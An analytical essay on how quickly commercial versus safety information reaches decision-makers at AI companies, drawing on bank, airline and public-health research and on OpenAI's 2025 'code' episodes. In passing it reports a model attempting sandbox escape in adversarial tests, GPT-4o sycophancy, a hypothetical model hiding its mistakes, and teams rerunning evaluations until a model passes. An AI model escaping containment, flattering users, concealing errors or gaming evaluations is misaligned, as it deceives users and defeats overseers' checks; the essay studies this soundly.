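# How fast commercial and safety information reaches decision-makers inside AI companies

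## The claim and how it can be tested

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), repeatedly have to decide whether a model is ready for further training, for use by their own staff, or for sale. The people who make these decisions do little testing themselves and rely on information from the rest of the company. Some of it is business news, such as last week's user numbers or a rival's new release. Some of it concerns possible harm, such as a test in which the model misbehaved, an alert from a monitoring system, or a tester's feeling that something is wrong.

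A signal is any information that could change a decision if the person deciding had it. Commercial signals concern usage, revenue, competitors or a model's standing on benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. Safety signals suggest that a model, or the way a company runs it, could cause harm. The claim is that commercial signals reach decision-makers sooner than safety signals do, and in more measurable form. Either part could be true without the other, since a number can take longer to arrive than a hunch. The claim does not cover how decision-makers respond to the signals they receive.

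### Who decides what

Research teams train the models. Product teams turn them into products and set features and release dates. Safety teams run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Security teams protect the company's computers, which now includes keeping models inside their test environments. Executives settle disputes between these groups and approve the big launches. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and gets most of its information from executives. A decision-maker is whoever has authority to launch, delay, stop or fund something, so the person changes with the decision. For example, a manager might be allowed to approve a small change to a chatbot but not the same change to a new flagship model.

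The arrangement also changes from year to year. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centers, according to The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. In July the company put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. A memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* promised safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. On the commercial side, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a new chief revenue officer and a president, Greg Brockman, who was meeting more customers and teams than ever. These moves plausibly change who hears what first,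 though we can't tell by how much from an organisation chart.

Some further evidence comes from safety frameworks, the policies many companies publish on how they find and handle severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these documents on, among other things, whether a management-level risk committee meets regularly, whether rules exist for go/no-go decisions, and whether every key risk has a named owner. One framework scored 90% for its committee and zero for risk owners, so on paper that company has a group to hear about risks but nobody responsible for reporting a particular one. A separate question is whether anyone has stop authority, the recognised right to halt a launch, a training run or a test.

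### Hard and soft information

Much commercial information reaches people as numbers that a computer has already collected. In an A/B test, for example, some users get a new version of a product and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. In 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes a platform for such experiments. OpenAI wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that the platform had "already played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

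Financial economists call information of this sort hard information. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define it as quantitative, easy to store and possible to transmit impersonally, with content that doesn't depend on who collected it. A credit score is hard information because it means the same thing in any branch of the bank. Soft information is judgement or impression, such as a loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest, and it loses force when separated from the person who holds it.

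Both commercial and safety information can be hard or soft. A rumour about a competitor's plans is soft commercial information, and safety teams produce plenty of numbers. For example, the Axios journalist Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, noted that Anthropic reported publicly that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments, with tasks the model could not solve without escaping. The figure means something else without that caveat, so even hard safety information can lose part of its content on its way to decision-makers.

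Some signals carry both commercial and safety information. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Users apparently could not perceive some of these violations. A product team might track user sentiment for business reasons alone, but here it helped OpenAI find safety problems.

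### The path of a signal

An event leads to a decision in five steps. A person or monitoring program notices the event, someone records it, someone interprets it (which may mean ruling out a fluke), someone escalates it by passing the concern to a person with more authority, and a decision-maker decides. The channel is the route the information takes, such as a dashboard, a report, a meeting, a message thread or a page to on-call staff. Latency is the time from when anyone in the organisation first notices the signal to when a decision-maker has it in usable form.

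"Usable" matters in that definition. In *Getting information flow*, the sociologist Westrum (2016) describes information flow as getting information from the people who have it to the people who need it. He says it should arrive on time, in a form the receiver can easily digest, and with its "bill of lading" intact. A bill of lading is the document that travels with a cargo and lists its contents, and the caveat on the 1.5% plays the same role for that figure.

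A decision-maker may not know something because nobody inside the organization has noticed it (slow detection), or because somebody has noticed but the information hasn't reached the decision-maker (slow routing). Westrum's account of the ozone hole includes both. An American satellite was measuring the ozone layer correctly, but a computer on the ground edited out the odd readings, so the Americans didn't see the thinning. The British team in Antarctica did see it, but withheld its data for three years for fear of looking stupid. Better software would have helped the Americans but not the British, who already had the measurement.

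Routing can fail over something much smaller than a scientific reputation. In another of Westrum's examples, American helicopters and fighter jets had a near-miss in Iraq in 1992. People from the Army and the Air Force talked about it one night in a bar, but no one phoned to report it. In another encounter in 1994, fighter jets shot down two helicopters, killing 26 people.

Chemical plant engineers use process safety time to judge whether a response is fast enough. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. Chevron's *Process Safety Time* (2026) states that the whole response, including detection, human intervention and valve movement, must take no longer than the time available.

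The same arithmetic works for a launch. Let W be the time from the start of a problem to the decision or the harm, D the time until someone notices, L the latency and A the time it takes to act. The time left when someone notices is W − D, and a signal is in time only if L is shorter than that. To be of practical use it has to pass a stricter test:

D + L + A ≤ W

Comparing raw speeds is not enough, because speed matters relative to the deadline, and commercial and safety signals often face different deadlines. A safety signal that takes two weeks to reach decision-makers may do no damage if the launch is three months away, while one that takes two days may be useless if the launch comes first.

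### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company plans to launch a new model in ten days. Usage of its current model falls, and the same morning a tester begins to suspect that the new model hides its mistakes. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Fall in usage | Tester's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 0: a program flags a 4% drop | Day 0: the tester finds two answers evasive |
| Record | Day 0: the dashboard logs it | Day 1: the tester posts in a team thread |
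| Interpret | Day 1: an analyst rules out a holiday | Day 6: colleagues manage to reproduce the behaviour |
| Escalate | Day 1: an alert goes to the executive in charge | Day 8: the weekly safety report includes it |
| Latency | 1 day | 8 days |
| Time left before launch | 9 days | 2 days |

Both signals reach the executive before the launch. But if a proper retest takes three days, reporting the doubt and retesting would take eleven days in total, and there are only ten between the doubt arising and the launch. The executive can therefore only postpone the launch or go ahead without the retest.

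The eight days had different causes. Five were spent on interpretation, because a suspicion about evasive answers would be hard to pin down in any company. Two were spent waiting for a weekly report, because someone chose that channel, and that choice could be reversed. Only those two days are evidence that the company has set up a slower channel for safety information.

Small changes to the story show the four ways a safety signal can fail. The signal is late if the report comes out on day 12, and equally late if the tester notices nothing until day 9. It is unmeasured if it reaches the executive as "some testers have concerns", with no rate or severity, and is discussed in the same meeting as a 4% drop. It is filtered if the team lead cuts the line from the report or softens it to "minor issues", which people do for many reasons, some of them decent. It is outweighed if the executive reads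 the tester's full account on day 1, understands it and launches anyway.

Westrum describes a case of filtering from before the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The earthquake expert Kunihiko Shimazaki thought a tsunami there might reach 50 feet. The seawall was 17 feet high, and Shimazaki's opinions were edited out of committee reports. The actual wave was 40 feet. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) gives an example of a signal that was outweighed inside an AI company. Two employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. A faster channel would not have helped the two employees, because the executives had already received their e-mails.

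### What would count against the claim

The plainest counter-evidence would be commercial signals that were just as slow, and some were. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Complaints about quality from paying customers are clearly a commercial signal. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces them to three separate changes. The company reversed one after 34 days, fixed another after 15 and withdrew the last after four. It had begun looking into the reports in early March, but at first it could hardly tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. When a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop from the last change, Anthropic reverted it immediately.

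Anthropic said that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" a similar, earlier run of bugs, and that its privacy controls made the bugs harder to investigate by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Both episodes suggest that the speed of information may depend more on whether it is measured than on whether it is about commerce or safety. If vague complaints about quality travel slowly and a measured 3% drop gets immediate action, a measured safety problem might travel quickly too. The claim would still be true on average, because safety signals are more often vague, but the cause would be a lack of measurement rather than executives' priorities. A fair test therefore has to compare vague commercial worries with vague safety worries, and measured commercial problems with measured safety problems.

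Two other findings would weaken the claim. One is that almost all the delay comes before anyone notices a danger, and news of it then reaches decision-makers as fast as sales figures do. The other is that in most of the damaging cases, decision-makers had the warning signs but gave more weight to other considerations. The claim could still be true in that case, but it would explain very little about why the damage happened.

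Public health offers a model for a proper test. Under a target called 7-1-7, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete its early response within another seven. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, dated each step for 41 events in five countries. Of these events, 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target; only 27% met all three. In that sample, notification was faster than detection, with a median of less than a day compared with six days. When notification stalled, the obstacle was most often at the intermediate level, in the districts and provinces between the clinic and the ministry.

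But officials in those countries had hand-picked the events. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied the same clock to 1,435 events in Thailand, covering all those that met the national criteria and had usable dates, including successes. The order changed, with notification the weakest step at 73% on time, compared with 83% for response and 85% for detection. The apparent bottleneck can depend on the country and on who chose the events.

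### Limits of the evidence

No comparable public record of latencies inside AI companies appears to exist. A company that wanted to compile one would have trouble knowing when to start the clock. The health ministries avoided this problem by starting it when someone first records an event, but latency as defined above starts when someone first notices one. If a tester has a doubt for a week before typing it, nothing shows when the doubt began, so logs and messages will tend to make soft signals look faster than they were.

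The public instead has investigated failures, press reports and companies' own accounts, with the fullest record for OpenAI. Failures attract investigators, but a doubt that reached the right person and delayed a launch by a week usually leaves no public record. The known cases will therefore overstate how often safety information fails to reach decision-makers. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the one message that mattered, while the executive at the time may have had a hundred. Mills's sources say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, many of them not yet public and most not known to have done any harm. Someone has to decide which of these to bring to an executive.

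Employee testimony can also be hard to interpret. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), anonymous employees of several leading AI companies said that executives had become out of touch with the severity of safety risks. "Out of touch" could describe executives who never got the information or who got it and disagreed. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. A safety signal may well have arrived in time in that case, but the article doesn't report who raised it or how long it took to reach someone who could order the delay.

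## What experiments and field studies say about bad news moving upward

Since at least 1970, researchers have studied how bad news travels among strangers on public transport, loan officers in banks and managers of software projects. Nobody appears to have published such a study from inside an AI company, so all the evidence here is by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others. Some of the studies explain why people leave bad news out (filtering). Others examine the form it takes, and explain why a judgement loses force after the person who made it passes it on. The rest examine how much weight decision-makers give to the information they receive.

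### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The term goes back to Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, who published their experiment in 1970. Earlier studies had supported the idea only indirectly, because their participants were also trying to make a good impression. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser tried to remove the ordinary reasons for tact, such as a history or working relationship between messenger and recipient, or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message, but people were still reluctant to deliver bad news.

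A tester at an AI company has a history with the team lead and probably hopes for a promotion. The laboratory removed these reasons for keeping quiet, so reluctance could be stronger at the company. But the company also pays the tester to find faults and counts finding one as success, which could make reporting easier. I don't know which effect is stronger, so the laboratory result alone can't show how often testers keep quiet.

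*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment that used the lost-letter method. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried news that was good or bad for the addressee, and either important or trivial. Finders sent on more of the good news than the bad, but only when the news was important. This pattern held in every city except Madrid. The finders didn't know the addressee, so they are very unlikely to have feared for their standing with that person.

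People who hesitate to share bad news may be afraid of causing distress. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, set up an experiment among friends and strangers to separate concern for the other person's feelings from concern for oneself. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, varied the news and whether the recipient contacted the messenger face to face, by text message or by email. Reluctance was greatest for bad news, and the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good. If the same is true at work, neither a new reporting form nor a promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up will remove the reluctance.

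People also hesitate before delivering bad news, partly out of politeness, and they tell it more readily to uninvolved third parties than to the person it concerns. Both habits can delay the news. In a company, for example, half the team might have discussed a doubt over lunch when no executive has heard it.

In 2000, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organizational silence", in which staff across a company withhold concerns because they believe that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. Their paper was theoretical and had no data of its own. In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson published research on the unspoken rules people apply before they talk to a boss, including not going over the boss's head and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The second rule matters a good deal at AI companies, because a tester with only an uneasy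 feeling has neither. The tester may never report the doubt, and the company's message logs would then contain no record of it.

Software projects are the closest setting to an AI company where this kind of research exists. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) covers bias in both directions, since a project manager can make a project look better or worse than it is. Surveys of project managers link selective reporting to the executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicates. It also seems to be more common in large projects. These conditions carry over well to a flagship model, which is a large project with a powerful executive waiting for it. But an executive who knows that pessimistic bias has inflated some warnings has a reason to discount all of them, including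 the accurate ones.

### How a judgement loses force in a hierarchy

Information can also be lost when people are honest. The economist Jeremy Stein modeled this in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2002. The paper tries to explain why lending to small businesses tends to fall when a large bank buys a small one, even though the lost loans seem to have been profitable on average. Stein argues that small-business lending depends on soft information, which only the person who produced it can directly verify.

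A hypothetical bank has $4 million to lend through offices in Little Rock and Tulsa. Each office has two possible loans, each equally likely to be good or bad. In Stein's illustrative figures, a good loan earns $100,000 on $1 million and $190,000 on $2 million, while a bad loan earns $50,000 on $1 million. In the first case, each office has $2 million of its own. A loan officer who has researched both borrowers can put all the money into the good loan, while one who hasn't will split it.

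| The office's two loans | Chance | Earnings with research | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 1/4 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| One good, one bad | 1/2 | $190,000 | $150,000 |
| Both bad | 1/4 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average | | $170,000 | $150,000 |

Research is worth $20,000 to the Little Rock office. If a head office controls all $4 million, it can't see individual loans, but it can tell when both loans at one office are good. It sends all the money there if the other office can't match that. The Little Rock officer may have found one excellent borrower, but can't prove it. One time in four, Tulsa has two good loans and gets the entire budget, so the Little Rock research goes unused. The expected value of the research falls from $20,000 to $15,000, and the officer does less of it. Information is then missing because it wasn't worth collecting, even though nobody has lied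 or hidden anything.

The result changes when officers can prove what they find. Stein assumes that officers like running a larger budget, and they can win one with provable good news. With these returns, their incentive to do research can be more than ten times as strong as when each office has its own money. But officers report good findings and keep quiet about bad ones. Head office can't treat silence as proof of bad findings, because an officer who found nothing is also silent. If head office thinks there is an even chance that the officer has found something provable, silence raises its estimate of the probability of two bad loans only from 25% to 40%.

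In an AI company, a product team resembles Stein's loan officer. It can use rising usage, which is provable good news, to win staff and computing power, but it gains little by proving that its own model misbehaves. A safety team has the reverse incentive, because hard evidence of danger strengthens its case for resources. On Stein's assumptions, the people who build and sell the product should be the most likely to stay silent about hard evidence of problems, and they are also likely to see much of that evidence first.

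Stein's model also implies that soft information favours flatter organisations, because each added layer of management gives someone above another chance to override the people who know most. And if staff can harden information by documenting it, they will document too much, writing well-supported reports about whatever is easy to support and neglecting things that are important but hard to prove. An AI company could do the same by running the evaluations that give clean scores while nobody follows up an odd conversation.

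An AI company can usually save the conversation that worried a tester, so other people can read it or try to reproduce it, whereas a bank's head office can't replay the meetings that convinced a loan officer that a borrower was honest. Much of what begins as soft information in AI testing could therefore become hard with a few days' work, as it did for the tester in the invented example. Banks have moved in this direction too. Stein cites research showing that the average distance between small firms and their bankers grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s, which the researchers took as a sign that lenders were relying more on hard information.

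### What happened in 424 loan files

Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, tested the general idea on the files of all 424 corporate clients that a multinational bank in Argentina had in 1998. For each firm, a loan officer collected information from audited accounts and added their own assessment of matters such as the quality of management, scored from 1 to 7. The officer could approve some loans alone, while others went to one of four higher levels.

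At the two lowest levels, a firm whose subjective score was one standard deviation higher received about 50% more credit, other things equal, while the audited figures had no independent effect. At the three highest levels, the subjective score had roughly zero effect, and an increase of one standard deviation in the audited figures was associated with more than twice the credit.

The pattern held when Liberti and Mian tested two other explanations. The bank might have sent different kinds of firms to higher approval levels, or it might have given those firms to weaker loan officers. To test the first, they controlled for the variables in the rules of the bank's credit manual, which fixed the approval level before the officer began collecting information. To test the second, they compared loans at different levels that the same officer had handled.

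This study is relevant to AI companies because the bank's judgements were already expressed as numbers. The bank had also defined each score: a 3 for professionalism meant professional managers "at some key positions", and a 5 meant professional managers in all of them. The scores still had less influence at higher levels of the bank, and the loss was greater for more subjective items. So a safety team that turns "this model feels evasive" into "evasiveness: 5 out of 7" may gain very little, because an executive can't check the 5 without knowing the person who gave it.

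Personal contact seems to have helped. The drop came suddenly between the second and third levels, where approving officers began to sit in different buildings from the loan officers. Among the 54 loans at the third level, the loan officer's judgement appeared to count for more in the 17 that went to an approver in the same branch than in the 37 that went elsewhere, but the uncertainty around that estimate is as large as the estimate. The judgements of loan officers with seven or more years at the bank also lost less influence at higher levels. That result is suggestive at best, because it loses statistical significance if the dividing line moves to the median of six years. If both findings are real, an AI company would lose the least information from testers who work near the decision-makers and have known them for years, and the most from new or outside testers.

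Banks have tried to preserve such judgements by feeding them into the credit score itself. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) call this "hardening" and describe the mechanics as straightforward. How loan officers use the discretion it gives them is a separate question. Officers can influence a score even when its inputs are purely factual. Berg, Puri and Rocholl's *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* studied a bank that decided on hard information alone and rewarded its officers for volume. Officers increasingly entered an application several times until it cleared the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. A team has much the same temptation if it may rerun a safety evaluation until the model passes and a launch depends on the result. An executive who sees only the final score would want to know how many attempts came before it.

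### Why a number wins the argument

The tester's doubt may reach a decision-maker in words, alongside a usage figure. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) describes 21 preregistered experiments on choices of this kind, with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 2,000 people imagined being managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer had a 95% chance of advancing further and a 70% chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw these chances as numbers and some saw them as words. The researchers told them exactly what the words meant, for instance that "almost certain" was 95%, so everyone had the same information.

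| Shown as a number | Share choosing the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities | 27.9% |
| Neither quality | 32.7% |
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

When people saw both qualities in the same form, their choices did not differ significantly between numbers and words. When only one quality was shown as a number, people leaned towards the engineer who was better on that quality. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. It also appeared in a hiring task with money at stake, where people who saw the less useful test score as a number and the more useful one as a bar chart earned 6% less than those who saw the reverse.

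The researchers' best explanation is that numbers are easier to compare. The effect weakened sharply when they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward ones such as 51/68. People who felt comfortable with numbers showed a stronger effect, but mathematical skill made no detectable difference. Putting a number on an attribute didn't make participants rate it as more important. In a choice between restaurants, the effect persisted even when the price was a range of $25 to $45 instead of a single figure.

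The participants were mostly online and made a single choice, with no colleagues to argue with and no experience of the product. An executive can ask questions and may have learned to distrust certain metrics. But executives at AI companies spend their days with dashboards and benchmark tables, and comfort with numbers made participants more susceptible. AI companies also face this kind of choice. When OpenAI was deciding on its GPT-4o update of April 2025, it had to weigh favourable test numbers against some testers' sense that the model felt slightly off.

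The result about ranges suggests that a safety team's rough estimate with honest error bars could get much of the attention a precise one would. When no estimate is possible, the researchers advise stressing how large the unquantified consideration is, according to Chicago Booth. In the Argentine loan files, by contrast, scores lost influence even though they were numbers, most likely because of a lack of trust. Chang and colleagues gave participants no reason to doubt the figures, whereas a distant credit officer had to wonder how reliable a stranger's score of 5 was. To influence decisions, a safety number probably needs to be both easy to compare and possible to check.

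### When profits are at stake

A decision-maker can also understand a warning but give priority to something else. Airlines are useful for studying this because replacing a suspect aircraft model is expensive and public records show which airlines did it. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve combined data on airline fleets with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, reports that less profitable airlines reacted more strongly, even though richer ones could better afford to. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with poor safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell.

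Gaba and Greve explain this by firms' concern for survival. A struggling airline acts because it might not survive another accident or a scandal, whereas a prosperous one can. Firms react more strongly to whichever goal seems more important for their survival. On this account, commercial pressure can push a company towards safety when the danger seems to threaten the business.

That is somewhat reassuring, but these airlines were responding to a crash, which nobody could doubt. Most safety signals in an AI company come before any harm, and an uncertain signal is easier to see as a threat to the launch than as a threat to the company. The research also looks at what airlines did with their fleets, and an airline can sell aircraft while cutting corners elsewhere. INSEAD Knowledge notes good evidence that safety records worsen when profit margins are low.

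Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Dawn's (2015) summary, accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well short of them or well past them. Madsen suggested that managers close to a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. Accidents at large airlines are rare, so a difference between groups of airlines is weak evidence about any one company. If the pattern does carry over, the risk at an AI company would be highest when a launch date or revenue goal is just within reach, and the same warning might get more attention six months earlier.

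### The case for filtering

A company can't work without filtering, because an executive who read every test result would have no time to decide anything. Liberti and Mian describe the bank's rules as a case of "management by exception", in which a hierarchy saves its experts' time for problems that nobody below them can solve. *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions* (Vayanos, 2003) models an organisation in which combining information always loses something useful. It finds that the best structure is still a hierarchy, which suggests that some loss is unavoidable if decisions are to be made at all.

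A defender could also argue that senior people are right to discount subjective reports, because loan officers may favour clients they like and testers may be too attached to their own theories. The Argentine evidence offers some support. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profitability between firms approved at high and low levels of the bank. One might expect a difference if ignoring the loan officers' judgement had been a serious mistake.

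The null result is weak, as Liberti and Mian acknowledge. Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes defaults a poor measure of how good the original decisions were. The data also exclude rejected applications, so they can't show which good borrowers the bank turned away. And a bank spreads its mistakes over hundreds of loans. An AI company makes far fewer big launches, and one missed warning can matter more than many correct decisions.

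The defence also assumes that people filter by importance. The postcard experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because bad news fell behind good news there only when it was important. A filter that removes trivial complaints saves an executive's time, unlike one that removes whatever is most unpleasant to report, but the executive can't tell them apart because both produce a short, reassuring summary.

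The Argentine bank partly addressed this by setting rules in its manual for which applications went to a higher level, rather than letting loan officers choose. The rules used facts such as the size of the loan and the client's credit history, along with 11 exceptions that included broken loan conditions and an adverse change in the firm's risk. Those exceptions affected the approval level of only 48 of the 424 firms. Liberti and Mian reason that if a bank doubts that an officer can judge certain firms, it shouldn't let the officer decide which firms those are. An AI company could apply the same logic to a team that is about to launch its own model, and it wouldn't have to send executives everything.

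Such rules work only for dangers someone has anticipated. A bank can list broken loan conditions in a manual, but an AI company can't list every way a new model might seem strange to a tester. For unanticipated dangers, the evidence favours having few steps between the tester and someone with authority, and having a capable person make the first judgement. In Vayanos's model, ability is typically worth at least as much at the bottom of the hierarchy as at the top, although specialisation can reverse this. The person who first decides whether an odd result deserves another look may therefore need to be as capable as the executive who would eventually read about it.

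## How usage figures and rivals' releases reached OpenAI's leaders in 2025

OpenAI did not always pay attention to usage figures. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), traces the change to Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 to help develop commercial products and was running ChatGPT by 2025. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Turley said this was controversial at the time. Researchers had cared about whether a new demonstration impressed people, and asked why it would matter if anyone used it.

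In 2025, OpenAI's internal dashboards showed daily active users and how much the GPT-4o model contributed to the total, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). The company also shared the numbers with staff in town-hall meetings and on Slack. It watched LM Arena too, a public website where visitors put the same question to two models and pick the better answer. Figures like these can reach leaders without anyone deciding to report them, and they rarely need to be escalated.

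OpenAI had no similar measure of users' distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After August 2025, its safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By then, OpenAI had been counting its users for about two and a half years. This gap is good evidence that commercial signals reached its leaders in more measurable form. The company produced its estimate within months of releasing GPT-5, the model covered by the analysis, which suggests that it could have measured distress earlier.

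### The Code Orange of October 2025

In October 2025 Turley sent all employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about it. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with several goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name only one, increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, so the others may have included safety goals.

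Turley was treating the poor reception of a safer model as a business emergency. A product team can see on a dashboard every day how a safety improvement hurts the business, while the benefit is largely crises that don't happen. OpenAI did have a figure for the benefit that month. It said that changes to GPT-5 had produced a 65% drop in the rate of responses that didn't fully comply with its guide for mental health conversations. But a compliance rate is harder to compare with a loss of users than a count of people would be.

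A safety problem at OpenAI could get the same emergency treatment as a commercial one, though perhaps only once it had become a commercial problem too. OpenAI grades internal emergencies yellow, orange and red, according to Invezz (2025). The Journal reported that the company had declared an earlier code orange in the spring over sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. By then, GPT-4o's behaviour had already begun to damage OpenAI's reputation.

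The company-wide message raising the alarm in October came about two months after ChatGPT's growth began to slow, which The Information reported happened with the release of GPT-5 in August. The dashboards had presumably shown the slowdown much sooner, but executives still had to work out whether a disappointing August was a trend, and that takes time even with hourly data.

### From Gemini 3 to GPT-5.2

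The "code red" of December 2025 has a more exact public timeline. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Google's new model on 18 November, and the model overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena. On Monday 1 December, Altman told staff in a memo that he was declaring a code red to improve ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported the memo the next day. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) is dated 11 December, and OpenAI launched a new image generator five days later.

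| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since previous step | Days since Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Google announces Gemini 3 | | 0 |
| 1 December | Altman declares code red | 13 | 13 |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 10 | 23 |
| 16 December | OpenAI launches an image model | 5 | 28 |

OpenAI's leaders could read about Gemini 3 on the day it came out, so they did not spend the thirteen days before the memo waiting for news. Altman had also already addressed Google's progress in an earlier memo, described by The Decoder. He told staff to "stay focused through short-term competitive pressure" and said it was critically important that most of the research team keep working towards superintelligence. He was prepared for OpenAI to fall temporarily behind. He therefore already knew about the threat, but by 1 December he was giving it more weight.

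OpenAI moved people and money quickly after the new memo. It postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman wanted side projects such as the Sora video generator to stop for eight weeks. Teams responsible for ChatGPT began holding daily calls, and the memo encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) points out that the company was counting on advertising and e-commerce as major sources of revenue, so it was giving up one commercial goal for another. The article also cites someone briefed on the company's thinking, who said Altman sees a new competitor as a "pandemic" to be fought before it spreads. By the 7-1-7 standard for disease outbreaks, OpenAI would have easily met the targets for detection and notification but missed the seven-day target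 for an early response.

Altman's first priority was "better use of user signals", which he said should achieve results such as the top spot on LM Arena. These signals include one-click feedback on the chatbot's answers. Heavy reliance on them had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

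GPT-5.2 existed before the code red memo, so the ten days in the table are not the full time OpenAI took to build and test it. Business customers such as Harvey, Notion and Zoom had been trying the model for several weeks by the time it was released. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product business, told reporters that it had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped the release without determining its date, according to Fortune (2025). She also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

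Some employees asked for a later release so that the company could improve the model, and executives overruled them, the Journal's sources said. The request reached people with the authority to grant it, so the information was neither late nor filtered. But the sources didn't say that the employees were worried about safety, so the episode isn't evidence that executives overrode a safety concern.

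### Rivals and the time left for testing

Even if a competitor's release doesn't change what anyone inside the company reports, it shortens W, the time available before the company's own launch, in the inequality D + L + A ≤ W. That leaves less time for doubts still under investigation to become findings, and for findings to reach an executive who can act on them.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and groups only days to assess its models. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report, which drew on eight people familiar with the matter and appeared as the company prepared to release its o3 model. One current tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised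 safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

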